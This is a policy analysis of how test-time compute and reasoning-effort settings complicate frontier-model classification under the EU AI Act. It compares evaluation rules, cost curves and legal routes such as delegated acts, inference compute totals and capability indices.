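The best argument for judging a model at its default setting is that most people use it that way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to reduce waiting times. Most users kept the medium default, even after Anthropic added start-up notices and an effort selector to make the setting more visible. For a regulator worried about the effects of mass use, a score at the default is therefore more informative than a score at a setting few customers use, and it is also inexpensive to obtain.

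The same episode is evidence against the default rule. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Under the rule, a model close to the line could have lost its frontier status in March and regained it in April, although its weights had not changed. A model may also have more than one default. The change did not affect customers who used the models through Anthropic's API, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company planned to test a high default for business customers.

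A regulator could deal with such changes by using the default on a given date or by averaging over the settings customers use. Neither method helps against misuse, because an attacker can select a higher level. The default is a limit only if nobody can change it. According to Fortune, subscribers to some of Anthropic's apps could not change it at the time, but Claude Code users could select higher effort for the same models.

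### The highest setting the provider offers

Any customer can buy the highest setting, so a provider can hardly deny that its model has the capabilities it shows there. A rule based on that setting is also easy to check. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single request, and that evaluators test dangerous capabilities at that level. Auditors could verify the declaration from signed technical specifications and usage logs.

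The highest setting does not always produce the best score, so the tester would have to try every commercially available setting and use the best result, which would cost somewhat more.

A harder problem is that limiting the comparison to settings the providers sell is arbitrary. In the example, the candidate leads at the highest setting because its provider sells an $8 mode and the reference model's provider doesn't. But a customer could run the reference model eight times at its default setting for $7.20 and choose among the answers. If this added 7 points, as parallel sampling does for the candidate, the reference model would score 79 and lead again.

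Caparelli Piochi also notes that an agent may make hundreds of requests in a single task, each with extended reasoning, so a ceiling on each request does not limit the total compute. The tester could allow both models a standard number of repetitions, but someone would have to choose that number, and the rule would no longer depend only on what providers sell.

### What an actor with stated resources could achieve

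Judgments about misuse should depend on how much a person with a given amount of money, time and skill could get out of the model. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly frame their evaluations this way because the upper limit of a model's capabilities is so hard to find. In *RL for LLMs*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) points out that safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million running a model.

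Which model is more capable then depends on the actor. In the example, an actor with 50 cents per task can afford the candidate at its default setting but can't afford the reference model at any setting, so the candidate is more capable for that actor. With $1 to $3 per task, the reference model is better. With $8, the answer depends on whether the actor knows how to run the reference model repeatedly and pick the best result.

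A description of the actor must also include whether they can check answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose by 15.5 points when the models received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct, and by 8.3 points without that feedback. Someone breaking into a computer gets this kind of feedback because an exploit visibly works or fails, but someone asking for expert advice usually doesn't.

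A provider that wants a low score could assume an attacker with little money or skill. Even a well-meant description of the attacker can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a fairly high mark for linking its tests to the resources of likely attackers, but notes that the developer does not specify those resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators register in advance how the assumed attacker determines the effort that evaluators put into a test. This stops them from adjusting the attacker profile after seeing the results, but the profile may still be unrealistic.

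Large budgets are also hard to test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person about a minute, millions for an hour of human work, and billions for a week. Brown says the only sure way to learn what a model can do after a month is to run it for a month. He therefore wants evaluators to project results from smaller budgets, but AISI says it is still an open question whether smaller runs can predict the results of larger ones. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers may not be able to anticipate everything users will get out of a model.

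### The whole curve of score against budget

Testing at several budgets avoids having to pick one in advance. Results from a single budget can understate what a model can do. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with a limit of 50 million. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability.

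A curve also shows which benchmarks the budget hardly affects. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 points on FrontierMath, averaged over six models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points.

The regulator needs a rule for turning the curve into a verdict. METR (2026) describes several ways to reduce a curve to one number but does not recommend a particular one. The table applies five of them to the invented example, assuming that each score rises linearly with the logarithm of cost between tested points.

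| Way of reading the curve | Candidate | Reference model | Candidate's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 per task | 71 | about 72 | Slightly behind |
| Score once the curve levels off | Not reached | Not reached | Unknown |
| Cost of scoring 76 | about $4.40 | $3 | Behind |
| Points gained per tenfold increase in cost, at the upper end | 7.8 | 7.7 | Level |
| Value minus cost, if a solved task is worth $10 | $6.10 | $6.30 | Slightly behind |
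| Value minus cost, if a solved task is worth $1,000 | $772 | $757 | Ahead |

The third row is the most useful here. The candidate scores 71 at $1 and gains 7 points when its cost rises to $8, so it reaches 76, a gain of 5 points, at 8^(5/7) dollars, or about $4.40. That is about 1.5 times the reference model's cost for the same score. A score of 72 costs $1.35 with the candidate and $0.90 with the reference model, which is also a ratio of about 1.5. In this range, then, the candidate can roughly match the reference model at 1.5 times the cost. Its lead at the highest settings comes from the larger budget of its top mode.

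The regulator could treat the candidate as matching the reference model if it reaches the same best score at no more than, say, twice the cost. The candidate would pass with that limit but fail with a limit of 1.2 times. The data don't determine the limit, so people would dispute the limit instead of the setting. Comparing costs at the same score also gives no figure when the candidate cannot reach that score at all. According to METR, that may be common when models come from different generations, because newer models often reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any cost.

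The last two rows are about value to a user. For each model, the user picks the setting that maximizes the value of the solved tasks minus their cost. The candidate is the better buy if a solved task is worth less than about $6, because its default is cheap, or more than $250, because the 2 extra points justify the $8 mode. Between those values, the reference model is better. This comparison helps a buyer, but a regulator would have to put a price on a solved task, including harmful ones.

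Whether a curve has levelled off depends on how the tester measures the gain from extra tokens. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8% on AIME problems with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The gain for each additional 2,000 tokens fell by more than half, but the gain for each doubling fell only from 8.7 to 7.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues use a logarithmic scale and count growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than 1 point. By that standard, both models in the invented example are still improving quickly.

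A tester can save money by deriving the curve from one set of long runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares security agents, does this by applying lower spending limits to completed runs. METR warns that such a curve may differ from one based on separate tests, since an agent that knows it has a small budget may work differently. Scoring also affects the curve. McFadyen and colleagues give a run full credit once it reaches a correct answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so their curves can never fall. These curves measure what a user could get if they recognised the right answer.

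Sometimes the choice of rule is unimportant because one model has both a higher score and a lower cost. On a benchmark of defensive security work in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models, and cost less.

### Must the tester treat both models alike?

Treating models alike can mean giving them the same budget or applying the same rule to each. The highest-setting rule applies the same rule but gives the candidate $8 per task and the reference model $3. In a product ranking, a difference in scores should come from the models, not the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same protocol and broad range of budgets for comparisons over time, including those that evaluators use for safety thresholds.

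Testing two models under the same protocol can still favour one of them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs of the same total length, counting a problem as solved if any of the short runs succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but newer models generally gained less than older ones. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, though the test had only twelve problems. A rule that relies on many short attempts therefore tends to help an older or weaker candidate catch up, while one that allows long runs tends to widen the gap, since AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets.

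One worry is that a generous rule would classify too many models. In a statement reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter say they assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Many more models could reach the bar if the regulator gave large budgets only to candidates. But giving the reference model the same long runs would raise the bar too, and on cyber tasks, judging by these results, probably by more than it would raise the scores of older candidates.

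A regulator trying to catch risk has reason to test the candidate more thoroughly than the reference model. A candidate that can help with a cyberattack does not become safer because a rival has improved. In the example, the candidate's best score is 78, above the reference model's default score of 72. If the regulator already considers the reference model dangerous at its default setting, it should be concerned about the candidate too.

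Providers choose a model's default reasoning setting mainly for speed and price, so its score at that setting does not mark any particular level of danger. A fixed capability level at which serious harm becomes plausible would be a better marker than the score of a reference model limited to its default setting. In a relative test like the AI Act's, running one model at a higher setting than the other mostly makes the result harder to interpret.

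A regulator may have no choice of setting if it cannot rerun the reference model and has only a published score. If that score was still rising when the test ended, a candidate that beats it has not necessarily matched the reference model. A candidate whose own score was still rising might also have caught up with further testing, so a provider can convincingly show that its model falls short only if the model's score has levelled off below one the reference model has already achieved.

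### A provider that sells only low effort

Suppose the candidate's provider stops selling high effort and parallel sampling. The default is then the highest setting on sale, so the candidate's score under the highest-setting rule drops from 78 to 60, although the model hasn't changed.

One argument for accepting the lower score is that the restriction reduces risk if users cannot get more out of the model. A regulator that ignored the restriction would give providers less reason to restrict their models. The provider would also lose its most demanding customers, so few companies would restrict a model only to avoid classification. But the provider can lift the restriction at any time, and it does not limit the company's own staff or a thief who copies the weights. Customers can also partly get around it, since $8 buys 40 requests at the default setting.

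A tester should at least try repeated low-effort requests, and preferably test the settings that the provider has withheld, because results from those settings seem to be better evidence of the model's capability. The regulator can consider the restriction later, when it assesses the provider's safeguards.

Hobbhahn and colleagues, in their proposal for the Joint Research Centre, consider two ways in which a provider might deliberately obtain a low score. It could make the model itself worse at the benchmarks, or it could test a capable model badly. Their countermeasures are:

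- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis and whistleblowers could expose violations.
- The regulator describes the test procedure in detail. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this makes bad testing unlikely on question-and-answer benchmarks, but less so on agent tasks.
- Reputation acts as a deterrent, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model.
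- If the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider claimed to use, the authority's result takes precedence.

The last measure would catch a provider that reported 60 at high effort when the authority measured 71, but not one that openly tested at low effort, because the authority would get the same score by repeating the provider's method. Reputation offers little protection either, since a provider can advertise 78 to customers and submit 60 to the regulator. To prevent this, the authority would have to choose the setting itself, and its higher score would have to override the provider's even when the provider had used a different setting.

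### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users decide how much computing to use. The developer can recommend a default but cannot enforce a maximum. Caparelli Piochi accepts that his proposed declaration works only for models that run on infrastructure the provider controls, and for other models he suggests disclosure in the documentation instead. That would tell a regulator which computing budgets the developer tested, but it would not limit how much computing users use.

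The stated-resources rule fits this case best. Users of an open model still have to own or rent the chips to run it, and long reasoning makes this expensive. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a summary of Ord's work, concludes that heavy use of test-time compute would make open-weight models somewhat less important. However, Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker using an open model does not have to get past a provider's safeguards. They also expect test-time compute to narrow the gap between open and proprietary models. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2 used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 on several benchmarks where it scored higher, a difference that many users could afford.

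### Scores that cost more than anyone would pay

Suppose a laboratory spends $5,000 per task and raises the reference model's score to 90. The candidate's provider might argue that its model, at 78, is now far from the frontier. The new score doesn't count under the default and highest-setting rules, because nobody sells that setting. It can count under the other two rules, but only if the tester also runs the candidate at a comparable cost. Otherwise a single expensive run could raise the score that every other model has to match.

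The regulator can't dismiss such scores just because no ordinary customer would pay for them, since a state might. The scores matter for assessing the threat from such a state, but hardly at all for ranking products.

A cheap model that succeeds only after thousands of attempts raises a similar problem. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system that solved almost no problems on the first attempt, more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million. If each attempt cost one cent, 1,000 attempts would cost $10 per problem and a million would cost $10,000, which is a thousand times as much for about twice the score.

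When a model matches the frontier by making thousands of attempts, whether this counts as a capability depends mostly on whether the user can check each attempt automatically. Such a match is therefore good evidence of frontier ability in programming or cyber tasks, but weak evidence of frontier ability in general. The reference model must also get thousands of attempts, and it might then pull ahead again.

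### Prices that fall after the verdict

Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the rates of decline Ruiloba Portilla estimates, that drop would take between two and three years, and the candidate's $8 mode would cost 30 cents or less after one year. The cost of running a single model probably falls more slowly, though.

A lower price doesn't directly affect scores at the default or highest setting, although the provider may respond by raising its default. Price matters most under the stated-resources rule, since the same money buys more reasoning when the price falls. If an attacker can spend $1 per task and the regulator expects costs to fall eightfold while the model is in use, the regulator should test the model at $8 per task now. This is especially important for open weights, which a developer cannot recall once people have copied them.

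If both models become cheaper by the same factor, their curves move together and the candidate still needs about 1.5 times as much money to match the reference model, so a verdict based on that ratio would stay the same. Comparing scores at $1 might give a different verdict, because $1 would then fall at a different point on the models' curves.

### Which rule suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Most suitable rule | Reason |
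|---|---|---|
| Judging the effects of mass use | Default setting | Most people keep it |
| Ranking products for buyers | Curve, read at the buyer's own budget | The best model depends on what a solved task is worth |
| Deciding whether a model on sale is at the frontier | Best score at any setting on offer, for both models | Customers can obtain it, and the provider cannot choose a lower one |
| Deciding close cases | Curve, read as the cost of reaching the reference model's best score | It separates a better model from a more expensive mode |
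| Assessing misuse and open weights | Most that an actor with stated resources could achieve | Attackers choose their own budget |

For a frontier test, the highest-setting rule is a sensible starting point because providers cannot easily manipulate it and outsiders can check it. It works less well when two models are close and their top modes differ greatly in cost, as in the invented example. A curve of scores across budgets solves that problem, but testing every model this way would be wasteful when most are clearly above or below the threshold.

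Part of the disagreement is about values and would remain even with perfect measurements. Someone who defines capability as what a model can do at any price will call the candidate a frontier model, since it scored 78. Someone who thinks a capability matters only once it is affordable will give more weight to the comparison at $1. The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. A strict rule risks missing a dangerous model, while a generous one could impose costly duties on companies whose models reach the frontier only in modes that hardly anyone uses.

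Experts may also reasonably disagree about whether to take a provider's own restrictions into account. Testing the settings a provider withholds is safer if providers often lift restrictions or lose control of their models' weights. But if restrictions usually hold, testing those settings would penalise companies for a precaution that works.

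## How could the legal test take test-time compute into account?

Any rule for choosing a reasoning setting would need a legal basis, but the AI Act's classification rules count only training compute. Researchers have proposed several ways to change that. How soon the EU could adopt one depends mainly on whether the Commission can act without a new law from the European Parliament and the Council.

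### What can the Commission change on its own?

The Commission can revise its guidelines at any time. But guidelines only explain how it interprets the Act, so they can't change the 10^25 FLOP threshold or create new duties.

A delegated act under Article 51(3) is binding, and can amend the thresholds or add benchmarks and indicators as technology develops. The text, which DATUREX reproduces in full, gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples. Longer reasoning is arguably neither, but the list isn't exhaustive. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. Under the EU treaties, it also can't change a law's essential elements. The Commission can therefore change a threshold's value or add a benchmark, but it probably can't change what the training threshold counts.

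Article 52(4) gives the Commission a separate power to update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate individual models. It could add test-time compute to that list.

Other changes need new legislation. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, although its latest amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), took less than eight months. Even where the Commission can act alone, it may choose not to. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update of the compute threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

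| Proposal | What is measured, and by whom | Trigger for the duties | Likely legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Training compute and type of post-training, by the provider | For example, 10^24 FLOP | Delegated act, with some legal doubt |
| Total that includes inference | All compute, by providers and cloud companies | A combined total, or unusually heavy use | New legislation |
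| Tests at several budgets | A score at each budget, by the provider or an evaluator | Matching the reference model at a stated budget | Guidelines for contested cases, delegated act for a general rule |
| Updated elicitation standard | Scores with the best current methods, by the provider | A new method that brings the model up to the frontier | Guidelines and Code of Practice, new legislation for cloud companies |
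| Capability index | A combined score after training, by an evaluator | A score close to the leading model's | Delegated act to add it, new legislation to replace the threshold |

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Toby Ord argues that test-time compute undermines compute thresholds, but he also suggests a way to keep them. Regulators would still count training compute but would apply a lower threshold to models post-trained for long reasoning. In his example, the general threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025, and the threshold for reasoning models is 10^24 FLOP.

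The same ratio in the EU would put the lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose at roughly that level, so the extra duties would reach almost every general-purpose reasoning model. A threshold of 10^24 fits the evidence better, since Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reasoning is worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. It would cover DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Caparelli Piochi, and narrowly miss Qwen3-4B.

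The law would also have to define which models count as reasoning models. A regulator could test each model at two levels of test-time compute and check whether the higher level raises its score by more than a set margin. But most leading models now reason at length, so in practice the rule would be close to a threshold of 10^24 for everyone. Ord himself objects that a second threshold adds complexity and leaves fewer bright lines.

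Open models create a loophole, because a developer could publish a pretrained model without reasoning training and let another company add it. The guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model once the modification uses a third of the original compute. DeepSeek needed only about 5% of the GPU time used to train V3 to turn it into R1. The second company could therefore say that its modification was too small to count, while the first could say that its model doesn't reason.

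The Commission could lower the training-compute threshold for all models by delegated act. It is less certain that it could set a separate threshold for reasoning models. Such a threshold would still measure training compute, but it would introduce a distinction that Article 51 doesn't contain. The Commission could avoid this doubt by setting the threshold at 10^24 for all models and exempting weaker ones when their providers contest the presumption, though this would mean more work for those providers.

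This would affect small companies most. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass even the present threshold within months. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, but only for large developers. The EU already applies that figure to companies of any size. Exempting small companies would probably require new legislation, because Article 51 classifies models regardless of who makes them.

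### Counting inference towards a total

Caputo discusses counting all the compute that goes into a model's development and use. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services would track how much compute their customers use to run a model. They would report use that exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless the customer had authorisation or was a trusted party. The regulator could then investigate what the compute was for.

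Setting a useful level for such a trigger is hard. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and took 10^25 FLOP to train, an agent running on it that generates 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber exercises, uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP by the simple formula. That is two millionths of the training compute, so a serious cyberattack could go unreported. Yet a popular service that used the same model to write 50 million answers a day, each 100,000 tokens long, would reach 10^25 FLOP in ten days. The trigger would mostly detect popularity, which the Act already considers through its criterion on business users. A trigger low enough to catch the single agent would also catch ordinary companies that use agents for programming. Caputo concedes that the approach may fail if dangerous uses don't need extraordinary amounts of compute.

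Privacy is the other main objection. To tell an attack from a large software project, someone has to learn what the customer is doing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring a training run. Customers could also avoid monitoring by dividing their work among several cloud companies or running an open model on their own chips.

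Ord's more basic objection is that the present threshold regulates dangerous objects, while a total that included inference would regulate their uses. The same weights could then be subject to the extra duties at one company but not at another.

This proposal needs new legislation. Article 51(2) refers to computation used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks it would take a very broad reading of that phrase to cover reasoning after release. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also place no such reporting duty on cloud companies.

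### Capability tests at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi distinguishes two problems with using a single test budget. The first, "threshold decoupling", is that a developer can train a model below the compute threshold and then use long reasoning to bring it up to the frontier, avoiding the stricter rules. The second, "evaluation staleness", occurs when a provider later offers a model at a larger budget than the one evaluators tested, so the results no longer describe the product.

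The EU test could include the tests he proposes at the provider's largest budget. The regulator would publish a list of budgets, and the provider would submit a score for each. The extra duties would apply if the candidate matched the reference model under the regulator's chosen rule. A provider that raised its maximum budget would have to test again.

Caparelli Piochi would also require providers to log the full reasoning of models in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request. Auditors could use these logs to check token counts and find answers that a limit had cut off. However, the logs would contain users' data, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer.

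Testing at large budgets is expensive. Suppose a regulator requires 200 agent tasks, each run at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and tokens cost $10 per million. The three rounds would cost $2,000, $20,000 and $200,000, for a total of $222,000. Running only 20 of the tasks at the largest budget would reduce the total to $42,000. The 2.79 million GPU hours DeepSeek used for V3 would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, so the full set of tests would add 4% to that cost. It would add 40% for a model trained with a tenth as much computing, though a smaller model would also be cheaper to run.

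Caputo suggests that regulators subsidise evaluations for smaller companies, or offer them free in exchange for a safety accreditation. A company could use the accreditation to attract customers or lower its insurance premiums, which would give it a reason to come forward.

The Commission would also need people to run or check the tests. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. Outside evaluators could do some of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent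 organisations in the company and give them access to internal systems and data. They could then test expensive settings before release, but the plan is voluntary and covers only one company.

Caparelli Piochi recommends adding technical annexes to the Code of Practice. That would help with stale evaluations, but not with threshold decoupling, because the relevant chapter of the Code applies only to models that already have systemic risk. For other models, the classification test itself has to include test-time compute budgets. The Commission could start by revising paragraph 35 of its guidelines to ask providers for scores at stated budgets when they contest the presumption. It would need a delegated act to make a benchmark with fixed budgets a formal indicator for all models.

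### A standard that changes as methods improve

A fixed list of budgets would become outdated as users find better ways to use computing. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that developers keep updating the standard of elicitation. Developers would follow agent leaderboards, code repositories and research papers, and reassess released models when a new technique appeared. They could also forecast what models would achieve with larger budgets. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for test-time compute, because researchers are finding regular scaling laws for it, but less promising for tools and other software around the model.

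Under such a standard, a model's classification could change even if its provider did nothing. If someone else published a better way to combine answers, a model that fell short of the frontier in March might reach it in October. This would make it hard for the provider to plan, and the Commission would have to apply the new technique to the reference model too. A yearly review, with an earlier one after a large measured gain, would be easier to administer than continuous reclassification. The Commission could describe such a review in its guidelines, at least for providers that have successfully contested the presumption, because those providers must already report substantial changes.

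Since no developer can anticipate every technique, Goemans and colleagues want regulators to consider the systems built on a model as well as the model itself. A company that builds a system far more capable than the model inside it would share responsibility for testing. These companies would be hard to find among the many that build ordinary products.

Other measures apply to the developer as an organisation, such as an internal rule that requires extra review before it offers extended reasoning. The Code of Practice already covers part of this for models with systemic risk. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and give the people they assign enough resources, including computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Goemans and colleagues warn that such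 requirements can turn into box-ticking, and that a licensing system could favour established companies.

For cloud companies, Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals. A sudden rise in a customer's computing use might justify a closer look only if an automated filter had also flagged the content and the customer had no known legitimate purpose. If the computing signal and the filter each wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless accounts, and their errors were independent, either one alone would produce 10,000 false alarms, while requiring both would produce about 100. But the errors may coincide, since a security company doing legitimate work could set off both. They acknowledge that the legal, technical and commercial feasibility of such monitoring is still unclear. Binding duties for cloud companies, like a licensing system, would need new legislation.

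They also address the objection that the underlying model still limits what extra computing can achieve. They agree that it does and would keep rules for models, but they worry that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the best models stay ahead. That is a good reason to watch smaller models, but it supports a test based on a fixed level of danger more than the Act's comparison with the frontier.

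### Which measures are ready to use?

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, 15 of which already have a basis in commercial products. The table shows those most relevant to the EU test.

| Measure | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request, including reasoning | In use | The company running the model supplies the count |
| Reporting capability evaluations | In use | The report is not independent proof |
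| Inspecting chains of reasoning | In use | The text may not show how the model reached its answer |
| Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | About 2 to 3 years | Major model providers don't offer it through their APIs |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | About 5 to 10 years | No major provider offers it |
| Measuring energy per request | Speculative | No major provider reports it |

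"In use" means only that the technology exists in commercial products, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Ansari finds that the measures work against users of low to medium capability when the company running the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against a state that runs a model itself. The ratings involve judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

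Token counts are an easy place to begin because providers already use them for billing. The Commission could revise its guidelines to ask for the average number of tokens per task alongside every benchmark score. It could also make the figure compulsory by delegated act, because Article 53(6) lets it amend the list of technical documentation that providers must keep. If providers measured the average on a standard set of test tasks, they would not need to monitor individual users.

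### An index measured after training

Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with a capability index suggests an alternative to a training-compute threshold, though he was discussing voluntary limits that developers might adopt to slow progress, not the EU test. An index measured after all training includes the gains from reinforcement learning. If it is measured at a stated reasoning setting, it also includes the gains from test-time compute.

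Rules that count only one input encourage developers to use others. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A training-compute threshold gives developers a reason to move work from training to inference. An index removes that incentive because it measures the result.

In an EU version, an evaluator would test each model at the best commercially available setting and compare its index score with the leading model's. The regulator would have to choose how many points behind the leader a model could be and still count as frontier. The top score on the ECI rises by about 14 points a year, so a margin of 5 points would include models up to about four months behind the leader. A fixed cut-off would be simpler, but over time it would cover more and more models that were no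 longer near the frontier.

Companies can manipulate a single measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Its loss on ordinary text would be high, although it would be nearly as capable as before. A broad index is harder to manipulate, but a provider could still train its model to fail certain benchmarks.

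The Commission could add an index and a cut-off by delegated act, because Article 51(3) covers benchmarks and indicators. It would probably need new legislation to replace the training-compute presumption altogether, because its power is to amend thresholds, not abolish them.

### Why keep training compute as a first filter?

An index gives the regulator less warning than training compute, because an evaluator can measure it only once there is a model to test. By then the company may already be using the model internally. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so providers could submit a loss-based forecast first and test results later. The forecast would not include gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

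Training compute is also easy to estimate, and the AI Office can use it to decide which models to examine. Caputo argues that the 10^25 figure matters more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act doesn't otherwise settle which of the many general-purpose models the Office should evaluate. Ansari wants rules for inference but would still keep training thresholds for initial screening.

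A staged procedure could combine the two. Suppose 300 models exceed 10^23 FLOP and 30 of them exceed 10^24. Giving all 300 a short test at $1,000 each, then running the $42,000 set of tests on each of the 30 largest, would cost about $1.6 million. Running the full $222,000 set on every model would cost about $67 million. The regulator could also add to the second stage any smaller model that did unexpectedly well in the short test.

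The Act has no such intermediate stage, however, because crossing the compute threshold brings all the extra duties. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, all 30 providers would have to comply or contest the presumption. Requiring providers only to take the test would need new legislation, although the Commission could invite them to take it and could then designate any models that matched the frontier.
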